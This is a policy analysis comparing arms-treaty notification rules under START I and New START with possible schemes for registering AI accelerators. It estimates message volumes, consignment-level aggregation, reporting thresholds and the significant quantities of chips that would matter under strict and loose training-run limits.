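# Notifying movements of AI accelerators: from hundreds of missile launchers to millions of chips

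## What the arms treaties tracked, and how AI chips differ

Notification is an arms-control procedure in which one party to an agreement informs another before or after a listed weapon moves or changes status. The United States and the Soviet Union included it in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear forces, and the United States and Russia kept it in New START, which ran from 2011 to 2026. Governments that wanted to limit or track artificial intelligence could try the same procedure on AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Like missiles, accelerators are physical objects, and large AI systems need very many of them. How well notification would work for accelerators depends on what made it workable for missiles.

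### How the treaties kept their lists current

START I's *Protocol on Notifications* required each party to hand over data on the missiles, launchers, bombers and facilities that the treaty covered within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to send a complete update every six months. Between updates, a party had five days to report a change in its data, giving the number and type of items involved, their location and the date. Some events required advance notice: 30 days for a new facility, and 90 days before the first missile left a new missile plant. The parties sent these notifications through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of government offices in Washington and Moscow. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that one event needed only one notification, however many entries in the data it changed.

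A count by type and place was enough for most items. Missiles for mobile launchers were harder to track because a truck or train can move them and a satellite cannot easily tell one from another. START I required each of these missiles to have a unique identifier, which the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines as a non-repeating production number that the owner applies using its own technology. If a newly built missile travelled in a launch canister, the owner put the number on both the canister and the missile's first stage. The owner had to report which canister went with which stage, which made it harder to secretly put a different missile in a known canister. The owner could not change the numbers afterwards, and inspectors had the right to read them.

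A new road-mobile missile from a monitored plant would have left a trail of messages. Before it passed the factory gate, where the other side kept permanent monitors, the owner told them its number, and a data-change message followed within five days. Once the missile travelled on to a base, a separate and faster rule applied. No later than 48 hours after the journey ended, the owner reported:

- the number and type of missiles
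- the facility and date of departure
- the facility and date of arrival
- the mode of transport
- the unique identifier

Loading the missile into a launcher changed its status from non-deployed to deployed, which required another notification within five days. If the loaded launcher later relocated, the owner gave 24 hours' notice before departure and reported again within 48 hours of arrival. The second report gave the launcher's position at least once every four days for any road travel outside its normal deployment area. The next six-monthly update listed the missile at its new location, and the other side could check the new totals against the old ones and all the notifications received since.

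According to the *Analysis*, these messages were meant to help each side prepare inspections and understand activities that its own satellites and sensors had detected. Each side could match the convoys it detected to recent messages and ask about any that had none.

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It capped each party at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, according to *New START Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit. The treaty kept the six-monthly database and the running messages. It extended the unique identifier to every long-range missile and heavy bomber, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011). The negotiators replaced the permanent monitors at Votkinsk, a Russian missile plant, with a message 48 hours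 before each new missile left. Inspections fell from 28 a year to 18, although some of the new inspections covered what had previously taken two.

### How long the list was, and how exact

Reif (2012), in *New START*, reported 1,800 notifications after roughly a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) gives a total of more than 2,300 by 17 May 2012. That is about five notifications a day from the two sides together, or 1,800 a year. If that pace held, they would have exchanged somewhat more than 20,000 by February 2023, but this estimate is extrapolated from the first fifteen months, and the true total could differ by several thousand.

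That month Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep announcing missile test launches. In June 2023 the United States said it was withholding its own data updates and notifications in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The list of launchers and bombers stayed under two thousand entries for both countries combined. On 1 September 2014 the United States had 912 and Russia 911, by NTI's figures. Missiles had their own entries, and the two countries had 1,322 deployed missiles and bombers on the same date. Counting each bomber once, the launchers, bombers and deployed missiles came to around three thousand entries. Spare missiles in storage, which the limit of 800 did not cover, added more. A small office could still have kept the list by hand. Traffic was also light, at 1,800 messages a year, or about one for each launcher or bomber, and some of those messages concerned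 inspections or facilities rather than movements.

The two governments cared about single items. Russia first declared 906 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers for 1 March 2014, then corrected the figure to 905, a difference of about 0.1 percent. The State Department published the correction on 1 July. The correction is good evidence of careful bookkeeping, but an outsider can't tell from it whether Russia left a launcher off the list altogether.

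Even a small sample of inspections gave the declarations some of their credibility. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes an example from Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, in which Russia loads extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles and lies about it. One random inspection would miss the violation nine times in ten. A year's ten inspections of deployed forces would all miss it about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so they would catch the lie about two times in three. Sampling works only if the declaration is itemized, because an inspector who looks at one missile must have a specific claim to compare it with.

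### From chip to cluster

An accelerator is a processor built mainly for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known. Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend series.

The chip begins as design files describing its physical layout, which the designer shares with a fabrication plant, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. That plant almost always belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory the chip needs and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor into one package, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute whose databases are the source of most public figures on the world's chip stock.

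The finished package is the smallest unit that a chip agreement would plausibly list. Server makers mount several packages in one machine (eight in Nvidia's DGX H100), and data-center operators stack the machines in racks. Nvidia's newer NVL72 is a single system that fills a rack, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts it as 72 GPUs. Operators network the racks into a cluster whose chips can work on one job. The leading clusters had passed 100,000 chips by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A cluster of that size would need about 1,400 NVL72 racks, so a database could list the same hardware as 100,000 chips, 1,400 racks, or one cluster.

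### Counting chips and counting capacity

Missile treaties could count every launcher as one unit. Accelerators differ so much in computing power that the number of chips is a poor measure of the total, and there are two common ways to correct for this.

US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, rounds this to 15,800. A chip performs roughly twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so without the multiplication a manufacturer could double a chip's rating by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

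Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure and TPP usually rank chips in the same order. Both are calculated from the manufacturer's specifications, which can differ from a chip's performance on real work.

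How far apart the count and the capacity can be shows in Epoch AI's estimates, made in January 2026, of shipments in the third quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Chips shipped | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 1,367,000 | 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 119,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 127,000 | 127,000 | 1.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 677,000 | 0.9 |
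| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 115,000 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 17,000 | 2,600 | 0.15 |

Google's v6e outnumbered Nvidia's B300 that quarter but supplied half as much computing capacity. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under export controls, adds very little to the capacity column, but a register of chips would still need a separate line for each one.

The five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped about 20 million chips by the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two totals happen to match at that date because sales of chips stronger than an H100 had by then roughly made up for the many weaker ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January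 2026) gives a lower figure of "more than 15 million" H100-equivalents, but it predates complete data for the last quarter of 2025.

The number of chips will not stay matched to the number of H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Its unit shipments had grown by about 65 percent in a quarter, while the capacity shipped had doubled. Total computing capacity is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, according to the same page. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026, in considerably fewer than 50 million chips.

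These are all outside estimates, and most have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. Revisions can be large. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million because of disclosures by Amazon (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is quantity. Twenty million chips is about ten thousand times the combined number of American and Russian launchers and bombers. Some arms control agreements have covered larger inventories than New START did. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, states reported their tanks and artillery by military unit. But no strategic arms treaty has covered anywhere near twenty million items.

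Ownership is a less obvious and perhaps more awkward problem. A government that reports its missiles owns them and can order an officer to count them. Private companies own most accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The owner is often not the user, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Because no chips moved, rules modelled on START I's, which record where an item is and whether it is deployed, would not have required a notification.

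A treaty database updated every six months also relies on most entries carrying over from one update to the next. Missiles remain in inventories for a long time. When START I came into force, the United States still had to report its remaining Minuteman I and Polaris A3 missiles, which were designs of the early 1960s. AI chips turn over much faster. Epoch AI found that, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Older chips go on doing other work after that. So far, additions would have changed a list of chips more than retirements. The world's stock of AI computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity on a year-end list would not have been there a year earlier.

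Chips also move in a different pattern from missiles, which travel occasionally throughout their lives for maintenance or redeployment. Much of a chip's travel takes place in its first months, when it goes from the packaging plant to a server maker and then to a data center, often crossing several borders and passing through several firms. After that it may stay in one rack until somebody repairs, resells or scraps it. Some chips are always on this route. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two. The remaining 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. They correspond to the treaties' non-deployed missiles, but they make up a large share of the total and would be the easiest chips to divert.

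AI chips are also harder for outsiders to see than the weapons were. Silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to photograph, so each side could check the other's treaty messages against images, which gave those messages more weight. A packaged accelerator fits in a carton. Satellite pictures and building permits do reveal big data centers, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate capacity; it puts Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. But the pictures show only the building and its power supply, so analysts have to infer the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected public data on more than 500 systems worldwide and still captured only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Estimates of smuggling are even less precise. Epoch AI puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million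 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders could monitor chips most easily when they are manufactured. Nearly all leading accelerators pass through TSMC, regardless of who designs or uses them, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. Huawei's chips, about 6 percent of the units in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain. Counting chips as they leave TSMC's plants would be the chip industry's closest equivalent to the monitored gate at Votkinsk.

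## How many messages chip-by-chip notification would produce

START's rules, applied literally to accelerators, would require a message for each chip whenever it moved or changed status. To estimate how many messages that would mean, this section uses a hypothetical country that has 10 million accelerators in service, adds 4 million a year and retires 1 million a year. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. The country's fleet is about a fifth of the world total projected for the end of 2026 if recent growth continues.

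### The sum for single chips

Assume that a new chip changes hands five times between the factory and the data center, with one notice per handover. Assume also that 5 percent of the fleet goes out for repair each year, with one notice when a chip leaves and another when it returns, and that a retired chip needs one last notice.

| Event | Chips a year | Notices per chip | Notices a year |
|---|---|---|---|
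| New chip changes hands | 4,000,000 | 5 | 20,000,000 |
| Repair, out and back | 500,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Retirement | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | | | 22,000,000 |

The example country alone would send twenty-two million notices a year, which is about 60,000 a day, or two every three seconds. That is about 11,000 times as many as the United States and Russia exchanged under New START, which was roughly 2,000 a year. *New START expires*, a news article from buzb.uz, gives a total of more than 25,000, which fits that rate over the twelve years before the exchange stopped.

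Handovers account for 20 million of the 22 million messages, so they are the main source of uncertainty. The average number of handovers per chip does not seem to be public, but the supply chain gives a rough idea. Google designs its TPUs, while Broadcom orders them from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google, according to Epoch AI. Such a chip may change hands only three times. Nvidia's chips often take a longer route, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the servers. A chip could change hands five times, going from TSMC to a board maker, a server maker, a firm that fills the racks, a distributor and finally the data center.

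Adding or removing one handover per chip changes the total by 4 million notices a year. With three handovers, the country would send 14 million notices a year, and with eight it would send 34 million. Requiring a notice when a chip is installed, as was required when a missile was deployed, would add another 4 million. Faster growth could add more notices than any of these changes. If the country's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, it would have to add at least 16 million H100-equivalents instead of 4 million, although the number of chips would be lower because newer ones are more powerful.

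### How often chips go out for repair

Operators publish figures on interrupted training jobs more readily than on replaced chips, and the two can differ a lot. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. The job had 419 unexpected disruptions in 54 days, including 148 caused by faulty GPUs and 72 by faulty GPU memory. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* projects an annual failure rate of about 9 percent from those two causes. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or about 17.5 percent a year. Dividing the Llama 3 job's GPU-hours by all 419 disruptions gives almost exactly the same figure, so Epoch AI's rate probably includes network and software faults too.

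Meta's newer numbers are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. The GPUs' own memory, processors and sensors caused 214 of the 678 interruptions that Meta classified, or about 3 a year per 100 GPUs. Devices on the PCIe bus, which connects GPUs and drives to the rest of the server, caused another 122. If all of those involved GPUs, the rate would be about 5.

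Many of these interruptions would not have led to a chip being moved. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 of them, all involving corrupted numbers, to seven servers. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which restarting resolved 73 percent. Maintenance records also include many problems that would not require moving a chip. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 41 percent of the tickets at a ByteDance cluster to hardware and 46 percent to software.

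On the other hand, a repair can move more chips than failed. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that an average of about 2 percent of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month. Failure of the board that holds the GPUs was a primary cause, and in most such cases the vendor had to repair or replace the system. If every crash had required shipping out a different full board, about 24 percent of the chips would have moved in a year. The true share must have been lower, since IBM's staff could fix some crashes on site by replacing ordinary memory modules.

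Some faults take many chips out of service without moving any of them. Modal runs more than 20,000 GPUs rented from large cloud providers. When one GPU goes bad, the company withdraws the whole server, then reinstalls it or gives it up, according to *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025). Faults in an operator's log are therefore a poor guide to movements, so an agreement would have to count chips leaving a building.

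The 5 percent repair rate is a guess, but the total depends little on it. The country would send 21.2 million notices a year if the rate were 1 percent, and 26 million if it were 25 percent. The retirement rate also matters little. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts between three and six years. Even if a third of the fleet retired every year, the total would rise only to about 24 million.

### The same chips by the consignment

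A consignment of twenty racks with 72 chips each contains 1,440 chips. The country's 4 million new chips would fill about 2,800 such consignments, and handing over each one five times would produce about 14,000 notices a year. That is 38 a day, or seven times the rate under New START.

This slightly oversimplifies, because chips are not in racks for the first part of their journey. One factory lot may supply several server makers, and one rack may contain chips from several lots, so the early notices would have to use some other unit. If the first two handovers were reported in lots of 500 chips, they would produce 16,000 notices, and the three later ones about 8,300. The total of roughly 24,000 would still be manageable.

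Repairs are harder to group into consignments, since chips fail one at a time and in different places. If repairs and retirements stayed on single-chip notices, their 2 million messages would outnumber the 14,000 consignment notices by about 140 to one. Retired chips could leave a rack at a time, which would take about 700 notices. For repairs, the parties could accept a periodic summary from each site. If the country kept its 10 million chips at 100 sites, weekly summaries would add 5,200 notices a year, bringing the annual total to about 20,000.

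### Serial numbers by the billion

Even 22 million notices a year is a small number by the standards of consumer goods. The EU's medicines verification system started in 2019 to keep fake drugs out of pharmacies. *Europe launches medicine authentication system to guard against fake drugs* (Moran, 2019) said it would cover 10 to 14 billion packs a year. The system now handles about 14 billion transactions a year and has more than 145,000 connected users, according to *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation by Queirós from the organization that coordinates it. At that rate, it would process the example country's annual notices in about 14 hours.

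The EU's tobacco tracking system, also from 2019, had data on 112 billion unique identifiers by February 2023. Joossens and Roman (2025), in *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations*, estimate that the total would reach 180 to 200 billion by the end of 2025. Chip notices would also be easy to store. At one kilobyte each, a year's worth would take up 22 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

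The medicines system mainly checks packs at the two ends of the supply chain and does not need a report from every warehouse in between. Each pack carries a square barcode with a product code, a random serial number, a batch number and an expiry date, as Hello Pharma's *EU FMD Serialization Requirements* describes. The manufacturer uploads the serial number to a database. A pharmacist scans the pack before dispensing it and, if the number is valid, marks it as used so that nobody can sell a second pack under the same number.

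Tobacco companies also have to report the stops along the way. Manufacturers, importers and distributors report each movement to a first data store, which passes a copy to a central one, according to the OECD. The companies must also record payments, according to the Public Health Agency of Sweden's *The traceability system for tobacco products*. An investigator can therefore compare where the goods went with who paid for them.

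The trade uses a method it calls aggregation to avoid scanning every packet at every stop. When packets go into a carton, the packing line reads their codes, puts a new code on the carton and records which packets are inside. The packers do the same for cartons in a case and cases on a pallet. If a case holds 500 packets and a pallet holds 20 cases, one scan of the pallet updates the location of 10,000 packets.

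Aggregation would suit accelerators well. A server maker could link each chip's serial number to a board, each board to a rack, and each rack to a consignment, so that one message about the consignment updated 1,440 records. The country could then keep a list of every chip while sending only tens of thousands of messages a year. START's pairing of canister and missile numbers was a small version of this.

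The links need updating, though. A technician who swaps a board has to report the swap, or every later scan of that rack will update the records of the wrong chips. This is a bigger problem for chips than for cigarettes, because a case of cigarettes usually stays closed until somebody sells the contents, while technicians keep opening racks for years.

Getting every company to take part is also slow. Seven months after the medicines system started, an estimated 40 percent of manufacturers and 25 percent of pharmacies, wholesalers and other users had not yet connected, according to *Track & Trace*, an industry news report. Some of those manufacturers may have had nothing to ship, but a record of every handover has a gap wherever a company is missing. A chip registry could start with few companies. Convergence Analysis, a research group that proposed a US registry in 2024, expected that two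 or three American vendors could register most high-end chips when they were made. It thought reports of later transfers between foreign companies would be much harder to obtain.

### What does not scale

Computers can run the routine checks on 22 million notices, confirming that a serial number exists, that the sender was the last reported holder, and that the receiver has acknowledged the chip. Under New START, only about five messages arrived each day, so officials could read each one and think about it. If an official spent two minutes on every chip notice, the work would take about 730,000 hours a year, or some 430 full-time staff. A government could afford that, but it would learn very little, because a notice about one chip means almost nothing by itself. At the same pace, one person could read the 14,000 consignment notices in about three months.

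Resolving mismatches takes more work than reading the messages. If a receiver reports 1,439 chips where the sender reported 1,440, someone has to call both companies and perhaps open a rack. According to Queirós's figures, 0.08 percent of transactions in the medicines system raised an alert in December 2025. If the same share of single-chip notices did so, the country would have about 17,600 alerts a year, nine times the message traffic of New START. Most would probably be clerical errors, but officials would have to look into each one to rule out a stolen chip. Nobody could give each of those chips as much attention as two governments could give to whether Russia had 905 or 906 launchers and bombers.

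Physical inspections are the hardest part to scale. The United States and Russia each carried out 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department, or about one for every 50 notifications. At the same ratio, single-chip notices would require 440,000 inspections a year and consignment notices would require 280. With single-chip notices, inspectors would have to sample only a tiny fraction.

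After the New START notifications stopped, American officials could still use satellites and other remote collection to judge that Russia might have slightly exceeded its warhead limit in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. A government that stopped receiving notices about cartons of chips would have no comparable way to track them.

A large database is also of little use unless somebody analyzes it. Joossens and Roman, who work for an anti-tobacco group in Brussels, complain that after six years there is still no report on whether the EU's tobacco system works, and that outsiders cannot tell whether investigators use it. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) does not settle either question, but it finds that the EU has no reliable estimate of the size of the illegal market. Authorities have found illegal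 cigarette factories in almost every member state, and those factories have no reason to register their packets in the system.

Secret production of advanced chips is a smaller worry than diversion, because few plants can make them. A smuggler who takes chips out of a warehouse will not file a notice, so there is no false message for a computer to catch. If the chips were not due to move, the database will keep listing them at the warehouse until somebody counts the stock.

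## Deciding how many chips matter and where reporting starts

One missing accelerator matters very little, because it would need decades to train even a fairly modest language model, whereas one missing launcher mattered under New START because it could deliver several nuclear warheads. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with plutonium, which some plants handle by the tonne. A few missing grams are probably a measurement error, but several missing kilograms could be enough for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb.

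A chip agreement needs a similar number, which depends on what the parties want to detect. They need to notice about a thousand missing chips, or even fewer, if they ban all but small training runs, but can tolerate losses a hundred times larger if they care only about the largest projects. The reporting threshold, below which nobody has to file anything, must be lower than the significant quantity. Otherwise, someone could collect that many chips from unreported holdings.

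### From a training run to a number of chips

Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, chose the same measure in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau called computing power a reasonable proxy for performance and left room for a better measure later.

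The number of operations determines how long a run takes on a given number of chips:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

"Useful" excludes the time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 50 percent use, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, it performs about 10^15 useful ones. A thousand H100s would perform 10^18 useful operations per second and reach 10^24 in a million seconds, or about 12 days. A hundred thousand H100s would reach 10^26 in the same time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which would take the thousand chips about five weeks.

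To get a significant quantity, the parties can rearrange the formula and divide the operations by the time a secret run might last before anyone noticed. The strict agreement in the table bans runs above 10^24 operations, as MIRI's draft does, while the loose one bans runs above 10^26, a threshold that appeared in US rules in 2023 and 2025.

| Time before detection | Chips needed for 10^24 operations | Chips needed for 10^26 operations |
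|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 90 days | 130 | 13,000 |
| 6 months | 63 | 6,300 |
| 1 year | 32 | 3,200 |

Reasonable round figures are 1,000 H100-equivalents for the strict agreement and 100,000 for the loose one. With that many chips, a violator could finish the run before any periodic report or routine inspection was due. A smaller hidden cluster would have to run for longer, so satellites, informants and stocktakes would be more likely to expose it. Parties that expect little help from those sources should use the row that matches the interval between their physical counts. With a count every 90 days, both figures would be about an eighth as large.

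The formula covers only the final training run. Developers usually make many smaller test runs first, so a secret project would probably need more chips or more time than the table shows. If the parties count chips instead of capacity, newer hardware would lower the number needed, since 400 of Nvidia's B300s do roughly the work of 1,000 H100s.

In the example country, which has 10 million accelerators in service, the loose quantity is 1 percent of the fleet and the strict quantity is 0.01 percent. Accounts under a strict chip agreement would therefore need to be about ten times more exact than Russia's one-launcher correction of 2014.

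### Why MIRI's draft draws the line at 16

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities under international monitoring, and track the chips through registers and transfer notices. Smaller holdings could stay where they are.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 mainly because of training time. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so the owner of an exempt cluster could do a small run that would in principle need approval. But the same chips would need two years to reach 10^24, and by then the hardware would be aging and the result probably out of date.

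Price was another consideration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own that many, and keeping some old game consoles would not put anyone over the threshold. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that enforcing a limit of 16 would be a challenge, but they say it might have to fall to 8.

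A set of chips meets the definition if either its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. One NVL72 rack would meet the definition, as would three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Two such servers would be exempt because they have exactly 16 chips.

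The two-year delay applies only to models trained from scratch. The draft also bans additional training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations, because people can already download many capable models and could improve them. Someone with sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, could reach that limit in about 73 days without having to declare a chip. Extending the delay to two years would require a reporting threshold of about 1.6 H100-equivalents, which a single B300 would exceed. The parties probably can't enforce this part of the draft through chip accounts, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as informants.

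As an alternative to a single deadline, the draft's commentary suggests starting with the largest sites. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would declare them within the first 10 days, owners of more than 10,000 within the next 30 days, and so on. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a government that wanted to hide chips more time to move them into smaller sites.

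### Thresholds in US rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report their largest models and clusters. According to *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, an article in the data-center trade publication DCD, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners had to report any cluster that was in one data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

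DCD pointed out that the order did not make clear which number format to use for the calculation. About 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold using the 8-bit figure, and about 100,000 using the 16-bit figure.

The order set a much lower limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it did not lower the cluster limit to match. About 100 H100s can complete a run of that size in 12 days, so a developer could have trained such a model on a cluster hundreds of times too small to report. The government would have depended on the developer to report the model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

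The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau published in its *Framework* five days before that, set several thresholds in TPP. For most countries that were neither close US allies nor under an arms embargo, all exporters together could send one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license, and the buyer had to certify that it was still within that limit. Exporters had to notify the Bureau of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 202 H100s).

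The rule also capped the capacity that most of these countries could install under ordinary licenses through 2027 at 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s). Approved data-center companies had separate, larger allowances. Exporters were due to start complying in May 2025, but the Bureau announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026.

The notice that withdrew it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also introduced a new threshold, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The threshold concerns data centers that rent out computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*,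 the Bureau had held since 2009 that selling remote access to computers was not an export.

Suppliers now need a license for the chips if they know that a data center will provide such customers with more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the threshold applies to the computing power these customers can use. A data center with 100,000 chips could therefore stay below it by providing only 700 of them to Chinese companies. A notification threshold at the same level would require suppliers only to send a message, not to get a license.

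The table compares these thresholds using the same assumption of 10^15 useful operations per second per chip.

| Threshold | H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (proposal) | 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Declared facility and monitoring |
| Diffusion Rule, one shipment (never enforced) | 202 | 57 days | 16 years | Notice to the Bureau |
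| November 2026 rule (in force) | 758 | 15 days | 4 years | License |
| Diffusion Rule, one buyer's yearly total (never enforced) | 1,700 | 7 days | 2 years | License |
| 2023 order, cluster (revoked) | 50,000 or 100,000 | 6 or 3 hours | 23 or 12 days | Report to the government |

None of these thresholds would suit every agreement. To gather 1,000 chips, a violator would need 63 unreported holdings of 16 chips each, but only two holdings of just under 758. A threshold at the level of the November 2026 rule would therefore be far too high for the strict agreement. It would be easily low enough for the loose one, because a violator would need more than 130 such holdings to gather 100,000 chips and would then have to make them work together.

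Even a low threshold can leave many chips out of the accounts. If exempt holdings made up only 1 percent of the example country's fleet, they would contain 100,000 chips, a hundred times the strict significant quantity. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once owners have declared their clusters. That may be right for H100s, which are mostly in data centers, but the parties should check it against sales records before they choose a threshold.

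### Weaknesses of a fixed line

Any threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it, if only to avoid paperwork. DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center* describes a proposed plant just under the size at which the Welsh government would have to approve it. The developer may have had other reasons for choosing that size, but a reporting threshold for chips would probably lead many owners to build clusters of 15 or 750 H100-equivalents.

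The usual remedy is to add up everything one owner has, including its subsidiaries' holdings. The Diffusion Rule similarly added up a buyer's purchases from different exporters. MIRI's draft also forbids governments from splitting up clusters or rotating chips between sites to escape monitoring.

Adding up chips by owner works only if the authorities know who the owners are, and a chain of shell companies can hide that. It also misses customers who rent. A developer could rent 500 chips from each of ten cloud companies, none of which has reason to know about the others. To catch this, an agreement would need a second total of the chips each large customer rents across all providers.

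Separate sites can also work as one cluster if they are networked. The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data center, so two neighboring buildings might have escaped the reporting requirement. The November 2026 rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether the Bureau might count them together, and suggests that they consider serving Chinese customers from separate equipment.

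A test based on how the sites work together should stay useful longer than a fixed network speed, because engineers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections. But it is harder to apply. An inspector can look up a cable's capacity, whereas cloud companies routinely share some resources and copy some data between all their sites, and lawyers could dispute at length whether this makes the sites a unified whole. MIRI's draft uses both kinds of test and counts chips together if they have a fast connection or share a job. For chips with the same owner, the parties could avoid this question by counting them all together, wherever they are.

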